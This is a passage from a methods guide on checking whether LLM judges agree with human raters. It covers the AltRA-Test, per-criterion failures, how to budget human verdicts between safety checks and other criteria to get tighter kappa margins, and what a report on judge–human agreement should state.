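In crowdsourced data, different people often rate different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

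With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. This rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, although choosing the best prompt after seeing the results overstates the judges' performance. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations even random ratings began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1.

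A judge that passes on a whole dataset may still do poorly on individual criteria. When Calderon and colleagues tested models on images of skin lesions, every model passed on features involving colour, but the models struggled with features involving shape. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately, with one correction covering all the tests. Neither test accounts for which model wrote a response, so a judge that mildly favours some models could pass and still rank models wrongly.

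### Spending a fixed number of human verdicts

Estimating a kappa of 0.70 to within ±0.10 requires about 196 verdict pairs per criterion if the verdicts are balanced, or 1,568 for eight criteria. Suppose six of the criteria are balanced and two are safety checks that 95% of responses meet. If the judge and the humans fail the same number of responses, a kappa of 0.70 on a safety check means that the judge catches about 72% of the responses that the humans fail.

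An evaluator could spread the 1,568 verdicts evenly, concentrate them on the safety checks, or look for responses likely to fail and reweight the results afterwards. For the table, we assume that a second judge flags a tenth of all responses and that these contain 80% of the failures.

| Plan | Margin for kappa, balanced criteria | Failures per safety check | Margin for the share of failures caught |
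|---|---|---|---|
| 196 verdicts per criterion | ±0.10 | 10 | ±28 points |
| 600 per safety check, 61 per other criterion | ±0.18 | 30 | ±16 points |
| 196 per criterion, half of the safety verdicts on flagged responses | ±0.10 | 40 | ±20 points |
| 600 per safety check, half on flagged responses, and 61 per other criterion | ±0.18 | 123 | ±12 points |

Looking for failures improves the safety figures without making the others worse, though the gain is smaller than the number of failures suggests. In the third plan, the 40 failures give only about as much precision as 19 randomly sampled ones, because a fifth of all failures are among the unflagged responses and the sample contains only about one of these failures. The ±20 is therefore rough.

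The judge under test shouldn't do the flagging, because the failures it misses are all among the responses it passes. Drawing half of the 196 responses from those it passes and half from those it fails would give a margin of about ±33 points, slightly wider than with random sampling.

Verdicts also take more work when the responses are longer. People can produce 1,568 verdicts by reading 196 responses and grading each on all eight criteria, but the plans with 600 verdicts per safety check require them to read at least 600 responses. For long research reports, the third plan may be the best feasible one even if safety matters most. An evaluator repairing a rubric has more reason to spread the verdicts evenly, since any criterion could be the broken one. For ranking models, human verdicts are most useful when they cover every model's answers to the same prompts.

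### What to report

A report on judge–human agreement should state:

- the intended use of the judge, the aggregation level, the coefficient and the method of combining groups
- the number of verdict pairs in each group, and the number of independent responses and prompts behind them
- how many groups had an undefined coefficient, and how the calculation treated them
- a 95% interval for each figure, and whether the resampling kept related verdicts together
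- the lowest and highest figures across criteria, with human agreement on the same criteria
- for yes/no criteria, the four counts behind each coefficient

Fiedler adds that a report of model scores should state whether the scores are raw or corrected, and whether any correction used separate human labels for each model.

Most of this fits in a few sentences. For the 480-pair example, a report might read: "Pooled kappa over eight criteria was 0.70 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.80, from resampling prompts), based on 480 verdict pairs from 60 responses to 20 prompts. Kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.81 on seven criteria and was undefined on the eighth, where the judge and the human rater both passed every response."
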